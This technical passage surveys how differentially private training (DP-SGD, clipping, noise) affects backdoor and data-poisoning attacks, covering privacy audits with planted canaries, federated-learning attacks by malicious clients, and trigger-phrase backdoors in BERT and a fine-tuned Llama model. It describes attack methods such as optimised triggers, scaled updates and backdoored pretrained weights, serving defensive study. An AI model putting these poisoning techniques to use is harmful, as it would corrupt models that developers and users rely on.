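### Five hundred images against the noise

A common explanation for why private models ignore a few poisoned examples is the noise added in training, which is right for a single example but gets weaker as the number of examples grows. The clipping sweep by Razmi and colleagues, which used a noise multiplier of 5.6, shows how quickly it weakens. Its 50 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 512 make about 4,900 steps.

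Suppose the attacker has poisoned 500 images, which puts 5.1 in an average batch. If their clipped gradients all point the same way, their combined push on the weights is at most 5.1C. Only the noise along that direction can cancel the push, and it has a standard deviation of 5.6C, so the two are about the same size in a single step. The total length of the noise is much larger, about 4,000C for the half a million weights of the classification head, but nearly all of it lies in other directions.

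Over many steps, the push grows faster than the noise, because a constant push adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 4,900 steps, the push totals 4,900 × 5.1C and the noise has a standard deviation of 70 × 5.6C, a ratio of about 64. For one poisoned image, the ratio is 0.13, so the noise hides that image completely. Eight perfectly aligned images would match the noise.

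The 0.13 is also very close to the μ of Gaussian DP for this training run, and the 64 is the kμ that group privacy gives for 500 changed images. The guarantee comes from noise hiding a push of the largest permitted size, so it becomes vacuous when the noise can no longer hide that push.

Real poisoned gradients do not reach this maximum. They shrink as the network learns the trigger, although by then the attack has worked. They are also only partly aligned, because the photographs under the patches differ. But even if only a tenth of each gradient lay in a common direction, the ratio would still be 6.4. At these settings, noise alone could hide 500 poisoned photographs only if their gradients had very little in common.

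Something other than the noise, possibly the clean data, may therefore have weakened the 500-image attacks that failed in Razmi and colleagues' experiments. With 500 of the 5,000 base-class images poisoned, an average batch holds about 46 clean images of the base class and five stamped ones. Training on a stamped truck labelled "horse" makes the network more likely to predict "horse" for images with the patch, but also for trucks in general, and the gradients of the 46 clean trucks counteract the second effect. Clipping limits the stamped truck's whole gradient to a length of C, so any part that the clean trucks cancel uses up some of that length without strengthening the backdoor. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a stamped image's gradient contributes to each effect under DP-SGD.

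### Rare patterns

A private model could also fail to learn a backdoor because it learns all rare patterns badly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that DP-SGD lowers accuracy much more for small groups than for large ones. They found this for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for less common groups of species in nature photographs. Accuracy tended to fall most on classes where an ordinary model already did poorly.

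They examined the cause on MNIST by reducing the digit 8 from 5,851 training images to 500 and leaving the other digits alone.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only (C = 1) | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (σ = 0.8, ε = 6.23) | 77% |

Full DP-SGD lowered accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its images, only from 99% to 98%. Clipping and noise did far more damage together than either did alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the gradients of the rare class, the digit 8, are long enough to overcome the noise if left unclipped. Clipping cuts them down to about the size of the noise, so they can no longer correct the network's errors. After 60 passes with DP-SGD, the average gradient for the digit 8 was still 110 units long before clipping, compared with 11 for the common digits.

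*Inference and Interference* (2023) reports the same interaction for overall accuracy. At settings equivalent to ε = 1, a network trained with noise but no clipping reached the same final accuracy as one trained normally. Clipping slowed learning, and the combination did worst because the clipped model could not recover from the noise. The underfitting may therefore not be attributable to either clipping or noise alone. In the patch experiments of Du and colleagues and of Razmi and colleagues, the models trained with noise also used clipping, so we can't tell from those results how noise alone would affect a trigger.

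A model can have high overall accuracy despite this kind of underfitting. Razmi and colleagues' best DP-SGD model has high clean accuracy, so it is useful as a general classifier, but it could easily have failed to learn one rare pattern.

One experiment by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used something similar to a backdoor trigger. They trained a network to tell positive from negative tweets, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make the task easier, they appended a special emoji to 90% of the tweets, with a different emoji for each combination of sentiment and dialect. The two emojis for African-American English thus each appeared on about 450 tweets and indicated the label, much as a trigger patch does. The private models, at ε = 3.87 and 8.99, learned the standard American English tweets almost perfectly. They lost much more accuracy on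 the African-American English tweets than an ordinary model did, so they evidently had not made full use of the two rarer emojis.

The settings affect how rare a pattern must be for DP-SGD to miss it. In the MNIST experiment, the network partly learned a class of 500 images but could not learn a class of 50 with ε below 10. The calculated maximum ratio of push to noise is about 330 for the class of 500 and, if the other settings stayed the same, about 33 for the class of 50. So a ratio of 33 was not enough for a set of real digits, and the ratio of 64 calculated for 500 stamped images doesn't guarantee that a backdoor would succeed.

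A theoretical analysis by Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, leads to a similar quantity. They bound the test loss of each group of examples in a small convolutional network. The part of the bound that comes from privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (γ · Λ · F).

Here γ is the group's share of the training data. F is the length of the group's distinguishing feature divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Λ is C divided by the sum of the feature's length and the typical length of the background clutter, so it measures how severe the clipping is. The bound is higher when the group is rare (small γ) or its feature is faint (small F).

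A brighter patch is a stronger feature, which should help the attacker, but it also raises F and lowers Λ because a stronger feature produces longer gradients for DP-SGD to clip. For a very strong feature, the expression approaches the noise multiplier divided by the number of group members in an average batch. With 500 stamped images, that is 5.6 divided by 5.1, the inverse of the earlier single-step ratio. Beyond a certain brightness, the attacker gains more from poisoning more images than from making the patch more visible.

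Applying the theorem to backdoors is an extrapolation. Xu and Chen assume that each example contains one feature, which matches its label, whereas a stamped truck has both the features of a truck and the patch. Their analysis also predicts that privacy noise makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are test inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. If this holds for patches, private training could weaken a planted backdoor but raise the baseline trigger response.

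### Are poisoned images just another minority?

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that try to improve accuracy on minority groups without knowing who belongs to them. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a deliberately limited model, then trains a second model on data that repeats the examples the first one misclassified.

They applied it to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the smallest group was blond men. They also added poisoned images, stamped with the trigger and falsely labelled, equal to 1% of the training set. The first model's predictions didn't match the labels for 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned images. The second model was therefore trained on both more often, and the backdoor's attack success rate was 97.7%. When the researchers kept the poisoned images out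 of the repeated set, the rate was 0.3%. On Waterbirds, a smaller set of bird pictures, the corresponding rates were 20.4% and 0.5%.

The low figures come from the second model, which still saw other difficult examples more often than in ordinary training, so the poisoned images made up less than 1% of what it learned from. Even so, the two runs differed only in how often the poisoned images appeared, and on CelebA that difference determined whether the backdoor worked.

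Defences that remove unusual training examples can block a backdoor but reduce accuracy on minority groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, which drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. On a sample of CelebA, it held the attack success rate to 0.1%, but accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when they prevented EPIc from dropping minority examples. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no threshold on the loss can reliably separate poisoned examples from minority ones.

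None of these experiments used DP-SGD, but they raise the possibility that it weakens backdoors for the same reason that it is less accurate on minority groups, which is that it reduces the influence of rare and difficult examples. Just Train Twice increases that influence. The available evidence on gradients fits this explanation. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) mentions earlier work that linked the unequal loss of accuracy to groups with larger gradients, and Hong and colleagues found that poisoned examples also have larger gradients, at least at first.

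The results for clipping alone fit the rarity explanation less well. On MNIST, clipping without noise left accuracy on 500 honest images of the digit 8 at 93%. In the largest attack by Du and colleagues, also on MNIST with a clipping norm of 1, it held the ASR to 0.3%, although the attacker had about 300 poisoned images for each digit. The two studies used different networks and training settings, but a gap this large suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Unlike an honest 8, a stamped 7 labelled 8 contradicts thousands of clean sevens, and clipping removes the extra gradient length that might have let it outweigh them.

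A single experiment could test this by training networks on data that includes three groups of 500 images: stamped images with false labels, a separate class with correct labels, and images with a patch that agrees with their correct label. It would vary clipping and noise separately, including noise without clipping. If DP-SGD only suppresses rare patterns, the networks should stop learning all three groups at about the same settings. If the contradiction with clean data matters, the backdoor should disappear first.

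Which part of private training weakens a backdoor matters to anyone trying to make that training fairer. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a version of DP-SGD that adjusts each group's contribution according to how much clipping distorts that group's gradients. It also notes that clipping may make ordinary training more robust to outliers. If an attacker's images fall into a group that receives more weight, the attacker might regain some of the influence that clipping had removed, but nobody seems to have tested this version against a backdoor.

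## Backdoors as tests of the privacy guarantee

Researchers also plant backdoors to measure how private a training algorithm is. The group-privacy lemma limits how much k poisoned examples can raise the probability of any outcome. If they raise a probability by more than a given ε allows, the algorithm's true ε must be larger. This experiment, called a privacy audit, therefore gives a lower limit on ε, which the tester can compare with the trainer's proven upper limit. A large gap could mean that the proven limit is too loose or that the attack was weak.

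### From two detection rates to a limit on ε

The tester trains many models on a clean dataset and many more on the same dataset with k poisoned examples, always with the same private algorithm. A fixed test then tries to tell the two kinds of model apart, for example by checking whether a model's loss on a poisoned image is below some threshold. Let p₀ be the share of clean models that the test flags, and p₁ the share of poisoned models. With δ = 0, the lemma requires p₁ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀, and so

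ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k.

Suppose k = 2 and the test flags 10% of clean models and 60% of poisoned ones. The ratio of these shares is 6, so ε is at least (ln 6)/2, or 0.90. The tester can also apply the formula to the models that the test did not flag, which requires no further training. For example, if k = 1 and the test flags 40% of clean models and 80% of poisoned ones, the flagged shares give a lower bound of ln 2, or 0.69. The unflagged shares are 60% and 20%, which give a higher bound of ln 3, or 1.10.

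The number of models trained limits how large a value an audit can report. Suppose a tester trains 500 models of each kind and the test classifies all 1,000 correctly. The measured p₀ is zero, but the true p₀ could be higher. At 99% confidence, the tester can conclude only that p₀ is at most 1.1% and p₁ is at least 98.9%, so the audit can report at most 4.54/k, which is 4.54 for one poisoned example and 0.57 for eight. Training ten times as many models raises this limit by only about 2.3/k. Confirming ε = 8 with one poisoned example would take about 16,000 models of each kind and no classification errors.

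### Ordinary patches and poisons made for clipping

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea introduced this use of backdoors in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They audited DP-SGD on three small tasks: telling T-shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, telling airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and classifying customers in Purchase-100. For each task they trained a logistic model and a small two-layer network. On CIFAR-10, they put these on top of a pretrained network. The adversary could replace one, two, four or eight training examples and then test the trained model on the poisoned points. For each audit they trained 500 models of each kind to choose a threshold and another 500 of each to measure the two rates.

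Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary patch, a 5×5 white square in the top left corner. On Fashion-MNIST, it gave a lower limit on ε of at most 0.11, even for models trained with clipping and no noise. Those models have no finite ε, so the audit missed almost all of the possible leakage. On CIFAR-10, the patch never gave a limit above zero. They attribute this to the large number of poisoned images needed to affect a model built on pretrained features.

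On Fashion-MNIST, poisons designed to withstand clipping raised the lower limit on ε by a factor of 3.84 on average. In the main comparison across all three datasets, the proven ε was less than 12.3 times the lower limit in most cases, and 6.6 times in the closest. For the Purchase-100 network at a proven ε of 4, the audit gave a lower limit of 0.46.

The results depended heavily on the initial weights. DP-SGD's proof holds for any initial weights, so an auditor can start every model from the same ones, but an attacker who can only poison data usually cannot. The table gives the lower bounds for the Fashion-MNIST network, taking the best result from up to eight poisons.

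| Proven ε | Same initial weights, C = 1 | Usual random weights, C = 1 | Usual random weights, C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Infinite (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

With the same initial weights and no noise, the test made no mistakes and reached the limit of 4.54. With random initial weights and the tighter clipping norm, the measured value was 0.10 both at a proven ε of 2 and with no noise. Clipping and random initial weights were therefore enough to hide these poisons without added noise. All the models in the table had a training accuracy of 96–98%.

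A defender can't use one of these measured values in place of the proven ε in the group-privacy lemma. An audit that gives 0.10 shows that ε is at least 0.10, and a better attack on the same model could show that the true ε is much larger.

### What a 500-image backdoor implies

The usual patch experiments reveal little about ε, as the same formula shows. Suppose that 500 poisoned images raise a private model's ASR from 1% to 98%. The lemma also holds for averages, so these two rates can stand in for p₀ and p₁. The formula then gives a lower bound on ε of ln(98)/500, or about 0.009, even though the backdoor is nearly perfect. Allowing for δ = 10⁻⁵ hardly changes this bound, and converting the same rates through Gaussian DP gives about 0.023. Both bounds are far below the budgets of 1 to 8 that trainers normally report.

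A sharper test would not help much. Flagging every model with an ASR above 50% might separate the clean models from the poisoned ones perfectly. But even with a million models of each kind and no errors, the audit would show only that ε is at least 0.024. Showing that ε is at least 1 with 500 poisoned images would require more than 10^217 models.

A tester learns even less from a failed attack. When Razmi and colleagues held the ASR to 1% at ε = 2, an audit based on that result would have given a lower limit on ε near zero, which is compatible with a true ε of 2 or of 0.01. An experiment with hundreds of poisoned images can't show whether the proven ε is close to the true one, whether the backdoor works or fails. To find that out, the tester needs to use very few poisoned images, ideally just one.

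### Adversaries with more control

The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers a much stronger adversary than someone who adds pictures to a dataset. This adversary can see the model after every step and insert any gradient within the clipping norm. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) built six adversaries, each more powerful than the last, to find out which of these powers matter. Each adversary tried to detect a single planted example or gradient. The experiments usually used 1,000 trials, which is too few to show an ε above 5.60 at the confidence level they used.

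| What the adversary plants | What the adversary sees | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary example, chosen at random | Outputs of the final model | 0.31 at a proven ε of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| One example designed to be detectable | Final model | About a tenth of the proven ε |
| The same designed example | Model after every step | Slightly higher |
| A new designed example at each step | Model after every step | 0.37 at a proven ε of 2 (Purchase), up from 0.25 |
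| A gradient of the adversary's choice | Model after every step | Higher again |
| A chosen gradient, with the rest of the dataset also chosen | Model after every step | 3.6 at a proven ε of 4 |

In the last case, the adversary picks data that the initial model already labels perfectly, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the weights never change. The clean examples then add nothing that could obscure the planted gradient. The privacy proof covers such a run, even though the run doesn't train a classifier. The experiment shows that nobody can prove a much smaller ε for DP-SGD without ruling out some of these adversaries.

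Ordinary training data do not make DP-SGD far more private than the proof suggests, at least against an attacker who can choose gradients. On CIFAR-10, the 2021 audit with chosen gradients had found an ε below 1 when the proven value was 8. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the same kind of access and obtained about 7.1, using the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a model that reached 79% accuracy. DP-SGD's privacy had not changed, so most of the earlier gap came from weak measurement.

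Much of the improvement came from better statistics. The simple formula works well only if the test almost never flags a clean model. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for example, an attack on a Gaussian mechanism that flags 23% of clean models can flag at most 32% of poisoned ones. From those rates, the formula gives an ε of only about 0.3. The 2023 method instead estimates the μ of Gaussian DP, or a similar curve that accounts for random batches, and converts the result to ε. It also takes a measurement at every training step, so two training runs are enough.

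The 7.1 figure depends on those assumptions and on a Bayesian estimate of the error rates. A more conservative confidence interval gives 5.8 for the same network. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that common shortcuts in this field, including extrapolation from a Gaussian curve, can inflate the reported values and are not always formally valid.

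Nasr and colleagues also used their method to find programming errors. One faulty version of DP-SGD, with a stated ε of 1.27, clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The audit gave a lower limit on ε above 35. An audit using 500 poisoned images and 500 models of each kind would have missed the error, because it can't give a lower limit above 0.009.

The results were much weaker when the 2023 adversary could only plant one image before training and query the final model. The researchers trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without it, at a proven ε of 8. The highest lower limit on ε was about 1.6, on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet. Other datasets and networks gave much lower values, and a dataset of random pixels and labels gave no lower limit above zero.

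Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, came close to the proven bound without letting the adversary watch training. Their adversary tampers with a pretrained model once, before the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it with DP-SGD, and afterwards can only query the result. The altered model contains a unit that responds strongly to one target example and not at all to any other. If the victim's data include that example, its clipped gradient falls almost entirely on that unit's weights. No other example changes those weights, so only the noise obscures the effect. The adversary then compares the model's output on the target before and after fine-tuning.

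Feng and Tramèr's backdoor reproduces the worst case in the privacy proof at every training step. They demonstrated it on convolutional networks with most of their weights frozen, which made the attack easier to build and analyse. The backdoor reveals whether an example was in the training data and does not make the model misclassify stamped images. The attacker must also control the pretrained weights, not just some of the training data.

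### Audits that only plant data

An adversary who can only contribute training examples is closer to a real poisoner than one who can insert a gradient at each training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) draws the same distinction and notes that inserting one example into the dataset may be all an adversary can do in practice. Papers use labels such as "black-box" inconsistently, so a label alone doesn't establish what the adversary can do. For Pradhan and colleagues, a "hidden-state" adversary sees only the final model but may still interfere with intermediate ones, whereas Modi and colleagues use the term only for what the adversary sees.

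*PLRV-O* (2025), which proposes a different kind of noise for private training, includes an audit based on data poisoning alone. The audit uses the same white-square patch as the 2020 experiments, with 1,000 models to set the threshold and another 1,000 to measure ε. The measured ε was below the proven ε for both standard DP-SGD and the new noise, as expected from such a weak attack. A second audit, on text, used clipping-aware poisons but only 20 models per setting in the final test. Even with 20 models of each kind and no errors, an audit could not show an ε above about 1.2 at 99% confidence, so the low values in the text audit are not strong evidence of extra privacy.

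Better canaries, which are examples planted to test for leakage, can narrow the gap. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises them by repeatedly training a small network without differential privacy. The resulting images also improved audits of larger private networks, whether trained from scratch or fine-tuned. An attacker could therefore prepare poisons without access to the victim's model.

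According to Modi and colleagues, a 2024 audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro came close to the proven ε using a planted image and access to only the final model. However, *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes that line of work as using worst-case initial weights. An adversary who can also choose the initial weights has more control than someone who only submits a few photographs, and the 2020 results show how much difference this can make.

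The ε measured by audits can also fall while the proven ε stays the same. Modi and colleagues modified DP-SGD so that it periodically stops using the training examples that look most unusual by measures such as gradient length. They proved that this does not increase ε. In their tests, audits then measured values near zero, and the models lost little accuracy. The researchers accept that the modified algorithm could be more private than their proof shows, or that existing audits could be unable to detect what it leaks.

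### Detecting poison and controlling predictions

The nearly tight audits show that an adversary with enough control can get close to the proven limit with one training point. This rules out the explanation that private models resist patches because the proof greatly overstates what a single point could do. Part of the gap between the measured and proven ε in the weaker audits must therefore come from the attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, changing only the design of the poisons made the measured ε almost four times larger.

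But an audit only requires the tester to detect that the poison was present, while a backdoor has to change the model's prediction. Suppose an attacker adds one photograph of a truck labelled "horse" to the training data. Models trained without it give that photograph a 2% probability of being a horse, and models trained with it give 4%, with hardly any variation between runs. A threshold at 3% would separate the two groups perfectly. Yet every model would still classify the photograph as a truck, so the ASR would be zero in both groups.

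A backdoor can't work reliably without making the poison detectable. If poisoned models usually have a high attack success rate (ASR) and clean ones don't, measuring the ASR is a good test for poison. A limit on detection therefore also limits backdoors, but a successful audit does not imply that a backdoor would work.

By a rough estimate using Gaussian DP, one worst-case point could raise the probability of an event from 1% to about 25% at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The ε of 1.6 that Nasr and colleagues measured with one planted image corresponds to a rise from 1% to about 3%. Their measurement concerns the model's response to the planted image itself, whereas a patch attacker needs the model to respond to the trigger on new photographs, which it could not have memorised.

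Training with clipping but no noise can stop a large patch attack and still leave a single planted image easy to detect. Nasr and colleagues could tell CIFAR-10 models trained this way with one planted image from those trained without it, almost perfectly at a clipping norm of 10 and very reliably at 0.1. Yet the same kind of training almost completely stopped Du and colleagues' patch attacks on MNIST. The datasets, networks and poisons all differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

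## Evidence from federated learning and text classifiers

Group privacy gives no useful limit on attacks that poison hundreds of images, because k is the number of poisoned images. In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals compute updates on their own data, and a server averages them. There, k can be the number of clients the attacker controls instead. If DP covers everything a client contributes, an attacker with one client has k = 1, however many poisoned images that client holds.

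### Privacy for clients and privacy for examples

Client-level privacy, which Xie and colleagues call user-level privacy, holds even if a malicious client sends arbitrary updates, provided that an honest server clips the updates and adds the noise. At ε = 1, with a baseline trigger response of 1%, group privacy limits the expected attack success rate of one malicious client to 2.7%. If ε = 1 covers only single images and the client holds 100 poisoned ones, the group size k is 100 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

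With example-level privacy, each client runs DP-SGD itself, so the method doesn't restrain a malicious client that skips the clipping and noise. Skipping them exposes only the client's own poisoned images, which the attacker has no reason to keep private. Even a malicious client that followed the protocol would add one to k for every image it poisoned.

Client-level privacy also gives no useful bound against someone who controls many clients, such as 1% of 10,000 (k = 100).

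### Clipping with a little noise

Averaging would dilute a malicious client's update among dozens of others, so the attacker usually scales it up to compensate. The scaled update has an unusually large norm, and clipping removes most of the excess.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) was an early test of client-level DP against a backdoor attack. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round (50 out of 1,000). Tight clipping and heavy noise could stop it, but they greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise.

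Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used handwritten digits from EMNIST, with 3,383 writers as clients and about 100 images per writer. In each round, 30 clients trained the model. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s, so the trigger was a style of handwriting rather than a patch. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which helped undo the attack. The attacker knew the clipping norm and kept each update within it.

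When 3.3% of clients were malicious, or about one in each round, a clipping norm of 3 largely stopped the attack and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary digits. Most honest updates had a norm below 2, so clipping at 3 did not change them. Clipping at 5 did not stop the attack by itself, but adding a small amount of noise weakened the attack further. The attack was less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

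Sun and colleagues chose the noise for its effect on the attack and did not calculate ε. They call the method "weak" differential privacy. With the attacker controlling 3.3% of 3,383 clients, k is about 112. At a 1% baseline, the simplest bound falls below 100% only if ε is below about 0.04. The guarantee therefore can't explain the result.

### Noise from the clients or from the server

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared these defences with DP at stated values of ε. In their "local" version, each client runs DP-SGD, which gives example-level privacy. In their "central" version, the server adds the noise, which gives client-level privacy. The same ε is therefore a different guarantee in each version.

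The EMNIST experiment used 2,400 clients, with 24 taking part in each round, and a one-pixel trigger. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 clients, with ten per round, and the attacker labelled red cars as cats without altering the images. One participant in every round was malicious.

| Defence (ε for EMNIST / CIFAR-10) | EMNIST ASR | EMNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
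| None | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Clipping at 5 / 10 | 37% | about 90% | 26% | not affected |
| Clipping at 5 / 10, a little noise | 16% | about 90% | 14% | not stated |
| Noise from clients (3 / 2.5) | 10% | 62% | 10% | 67% |
| Noise from clients (7.5 / 7) | 47% | 82% | 43% | 79% |
| Noise from server (3 / 2.8) | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |
| Noise from server (8 / 6) | 38% | 83% | 48% | 82% |

(For client noise at ε = 3 on EMNIST, the paper gives the accuracy as 62% in one place and 69% in another.)

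Naseri and colleagues conclude that both kinds of DP reduce the ASR more than clipping or "weak" DP does. That holds for the smaller values of ε, but the size of the advantage depends on the clipping norm used for comparison. On EMNIST, clipping to a norm of 3 cut the ASR to 7% and kept accuracy at about 90%. Adding noise at the server with ε = 3 cut the ASR to 6%, only one point lower, and lowered accuracy by another 12 points.

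A smaller ε did not always mean a lower attack success rate. Clipping with a little noise has a very large ε after 300 rounds, yet it resisted the attack better than server noise did at ε = 8 on EMNIST or ε = 6 on CIFAR-10. DP does provide privacy that clipping lacks. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, an attacker guessing whether an image was in the training data was right 73% of the time with no defence, 72% with clipping and 58% with server noise at ε = 5.8.

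The lowest ASRs on EMNIST may reflect little or no backdoor effect. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it would give the attacker's label to about 2% of other digits at 78% accuracy, and about 4% at 62% accuracy, even without a backdoor. The paper defines the ASR on images as the share of triggered images that the model misclassifies in any way. But a model that gets 38% of ordinary digits wrong would be unlikely to misclassify only 10% of triggered ones, so the researchers probably counted only the attacker's label.

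The lemma's bound, which would limit the ASR to about 20% for a 1% baseline with one malicious client (k = 1) and ε = 3, does not apply here. If a single attacker takes part in every round, the assumption that the server picks clients at random fails, and the true ε for that client is much larger than 3. If different attackers take turns, random selection would need about 100 of them (k ≈ 100) to put one in each round. According to the text, the server clips the updates, but in the pseudocode each client clips its own, and a malicious client could skip that step.

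The researchers also ran two text tasks. On Sentiment140, a tweet dataset with 660,120 accounts as clients, the attacker wanted the model to label tweets containing "I feel great" as negative. Server noise at ε = 2.2 cut the ASR from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 55%, which is little better than guessing on a two-class task. On Reddit comments, where the model predicts the next word, the attacker planted three sentence endings. Without a defence, the model produced them 78–83% of the time. Server noise at ε = 1.2 reduced this to 39–50%, and accuracy fell from 19% to 16%.

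### When malicious clients skip the noise

In a second set of experiments, Naseri and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients. On EMNIST, all 100 clients took part in every round. With 30 malicious clients, using DP-SGD on every client reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 35%, but also reduced accuracy from 96% to 70%.

The attackers then skipped DP-SGD while the honest clients kept using it. The attack worked better than with no defence, and accuracy still fell, to 76% with 30 attackers. Naseri and colleagues explain that DP narrows the range of models an honest client can reach, so a client that ignores it can have more influence on the average. Client noise therefore helps only if attackers follow the protocol, either by choice or because they cannot change the software they run.

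Server noise avoids this problem, but it didn't stop the attack completely. With ten malicious clients out of 100, it lowered the ASR from 67% to 20% on EMNIST at ε = 3, and from 58% to 30% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.8. Accuracy on EMNIST fell from 98% to 82%. At these values of k and ε, the proof again places no limit on the ASR.

DP noise can also make malicious updates harder to detect. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, coordinated attackers averaged a 90.3% success rate against six defences at a moderate privacy budget.

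### Trigger phrases in text classifiers

Experiments on text classifiers are closer to the image experiments, because one party usually trains the classifier on data that others supplied. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a few training texts from one class and changed their labels. They relabelled negative film reviews as positive in IMDb, descriptions of companies as descriptions of educational institutions in DBpedia, and questions about places as questions about numbers in TREC.

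They report a corrected ASR, which is the ASR on texts with the phrase minus the rate at which the same model gives the target label to those texts without it. The result can therefore be slightly negative. The correction removes ordinary mistakes, but measuring the baseline response to the trigger still requires a model trained on clean data.

The table shows results for BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million parameters, with accuracy in brackets. For clipping alone and noise alone, it shows the setting with the lowest ASR among those that lowered accuracy by no more than five points. For clipping and noise together, it shows the only combination that Xu and colleagues report for each dataset.

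| Dataset | Poisoned texts | No defence | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 100 (0.4%) | 90.7% (88.2%) | −0.9% (84.8%) | −1.6% (84.1%) | 33.9% (86.8%) |
| DBpedia | 500 (0.09%) | 75.1% (95.6%) | −0.2% (99.2%) | −2.2% (98.9%) | 44.5% (99.2%) |
| TREC | 25 (0.4%) | 100% (95.8%) | 95.0% (92.8%) | 96.3% (92.4%) | 30.8% (87.4%) |

On IMDb and DBpedia, a well-chosen clipping norm stopped the attack without any noise. Xu and colleagues correctly emphasise that clipping and noise together worked better than either alone at the same setting, but on these two datasets a tighter clipping norm alone worked even better. The evidence for combining them is stronger on TREC, where a noise multiplier of 0.1 alone left the attack success rate at 80.2%, and adding clipping cut it to 30.8% at about the same accuracy.

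None of these models had meaningful privacy. The paper gives no ε, and the noise multipliers behind the table are at most 0.1. The noise-only runs may have included clipping, because their results at zero noise almost exactly match those for a clipping norm of 1. These runs still show that small amounts of noise can stop a trigger when clipping is loose or absent, which the image experiments did not test.

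The attack on TREC used the fewest poisoned texts and was the hardest to stop. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because TREC questions average only 11 words, so the trigger phrase makes up more of the text. The 25 poisoned questions are also about 3% of an average TREC class, compared with about 1% for the other two datasets. The number of poisoned texts therefore does not predict the ASR across datasets, even though it is the only property of the attack that the group-privacy bound depends on.

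The undefended DBpedia result seems to come from a bad training run. Xu and colleagues take the rise in accuracy from 95.6% without a defence to 99.2% with private training as a sign that private training can improve accuracy. But clipping at 0.1 also gave 99.0% accuracy, and it left the backdoor intact, with an attack success rate of 99.6%. The defence probably causes almost no loss of accuracy on DBpedia, and the true success rate of the undefended attack is probably higher than the reported 75.1%.

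Optimised triggers were harder to stop. Xu and colleagues searched for three-word triggers that already misled a trained model, then planted them in the same number of texts. On DBpedia, with a small convolutional network, a clipping norm of 10⁻⁵ reduced the ASR of the fixed phrase to 0.2% but left that of the optimised trigger at 98.6%. Stopping the optimised trigger required a norm of 10⁻⁷, at which the network was still 96.8% accurate. Some of the optimised trigger's success may not be due to poisoning, since the search looked for words that work without it.

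### Fine-tuning a larger language model

In a more recent test, Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf", inserted at a random position. The training set had 67,349 sentences, and the figures are averages over five runs.

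| Poisoned sentences | ASR, no defence | ASR, ε = 8 | ASR, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

Ordinary training on clean data gave 95.8% accuracy. At ε = 8, DP-SGD reduced accuracy by less than two points and almost completely stopped an attack that otherwise worked nearly every time. With ten times as many poisoned sentences, DP-SGD stopped only half of the attack, and with fifty times as many it made almost no difference.

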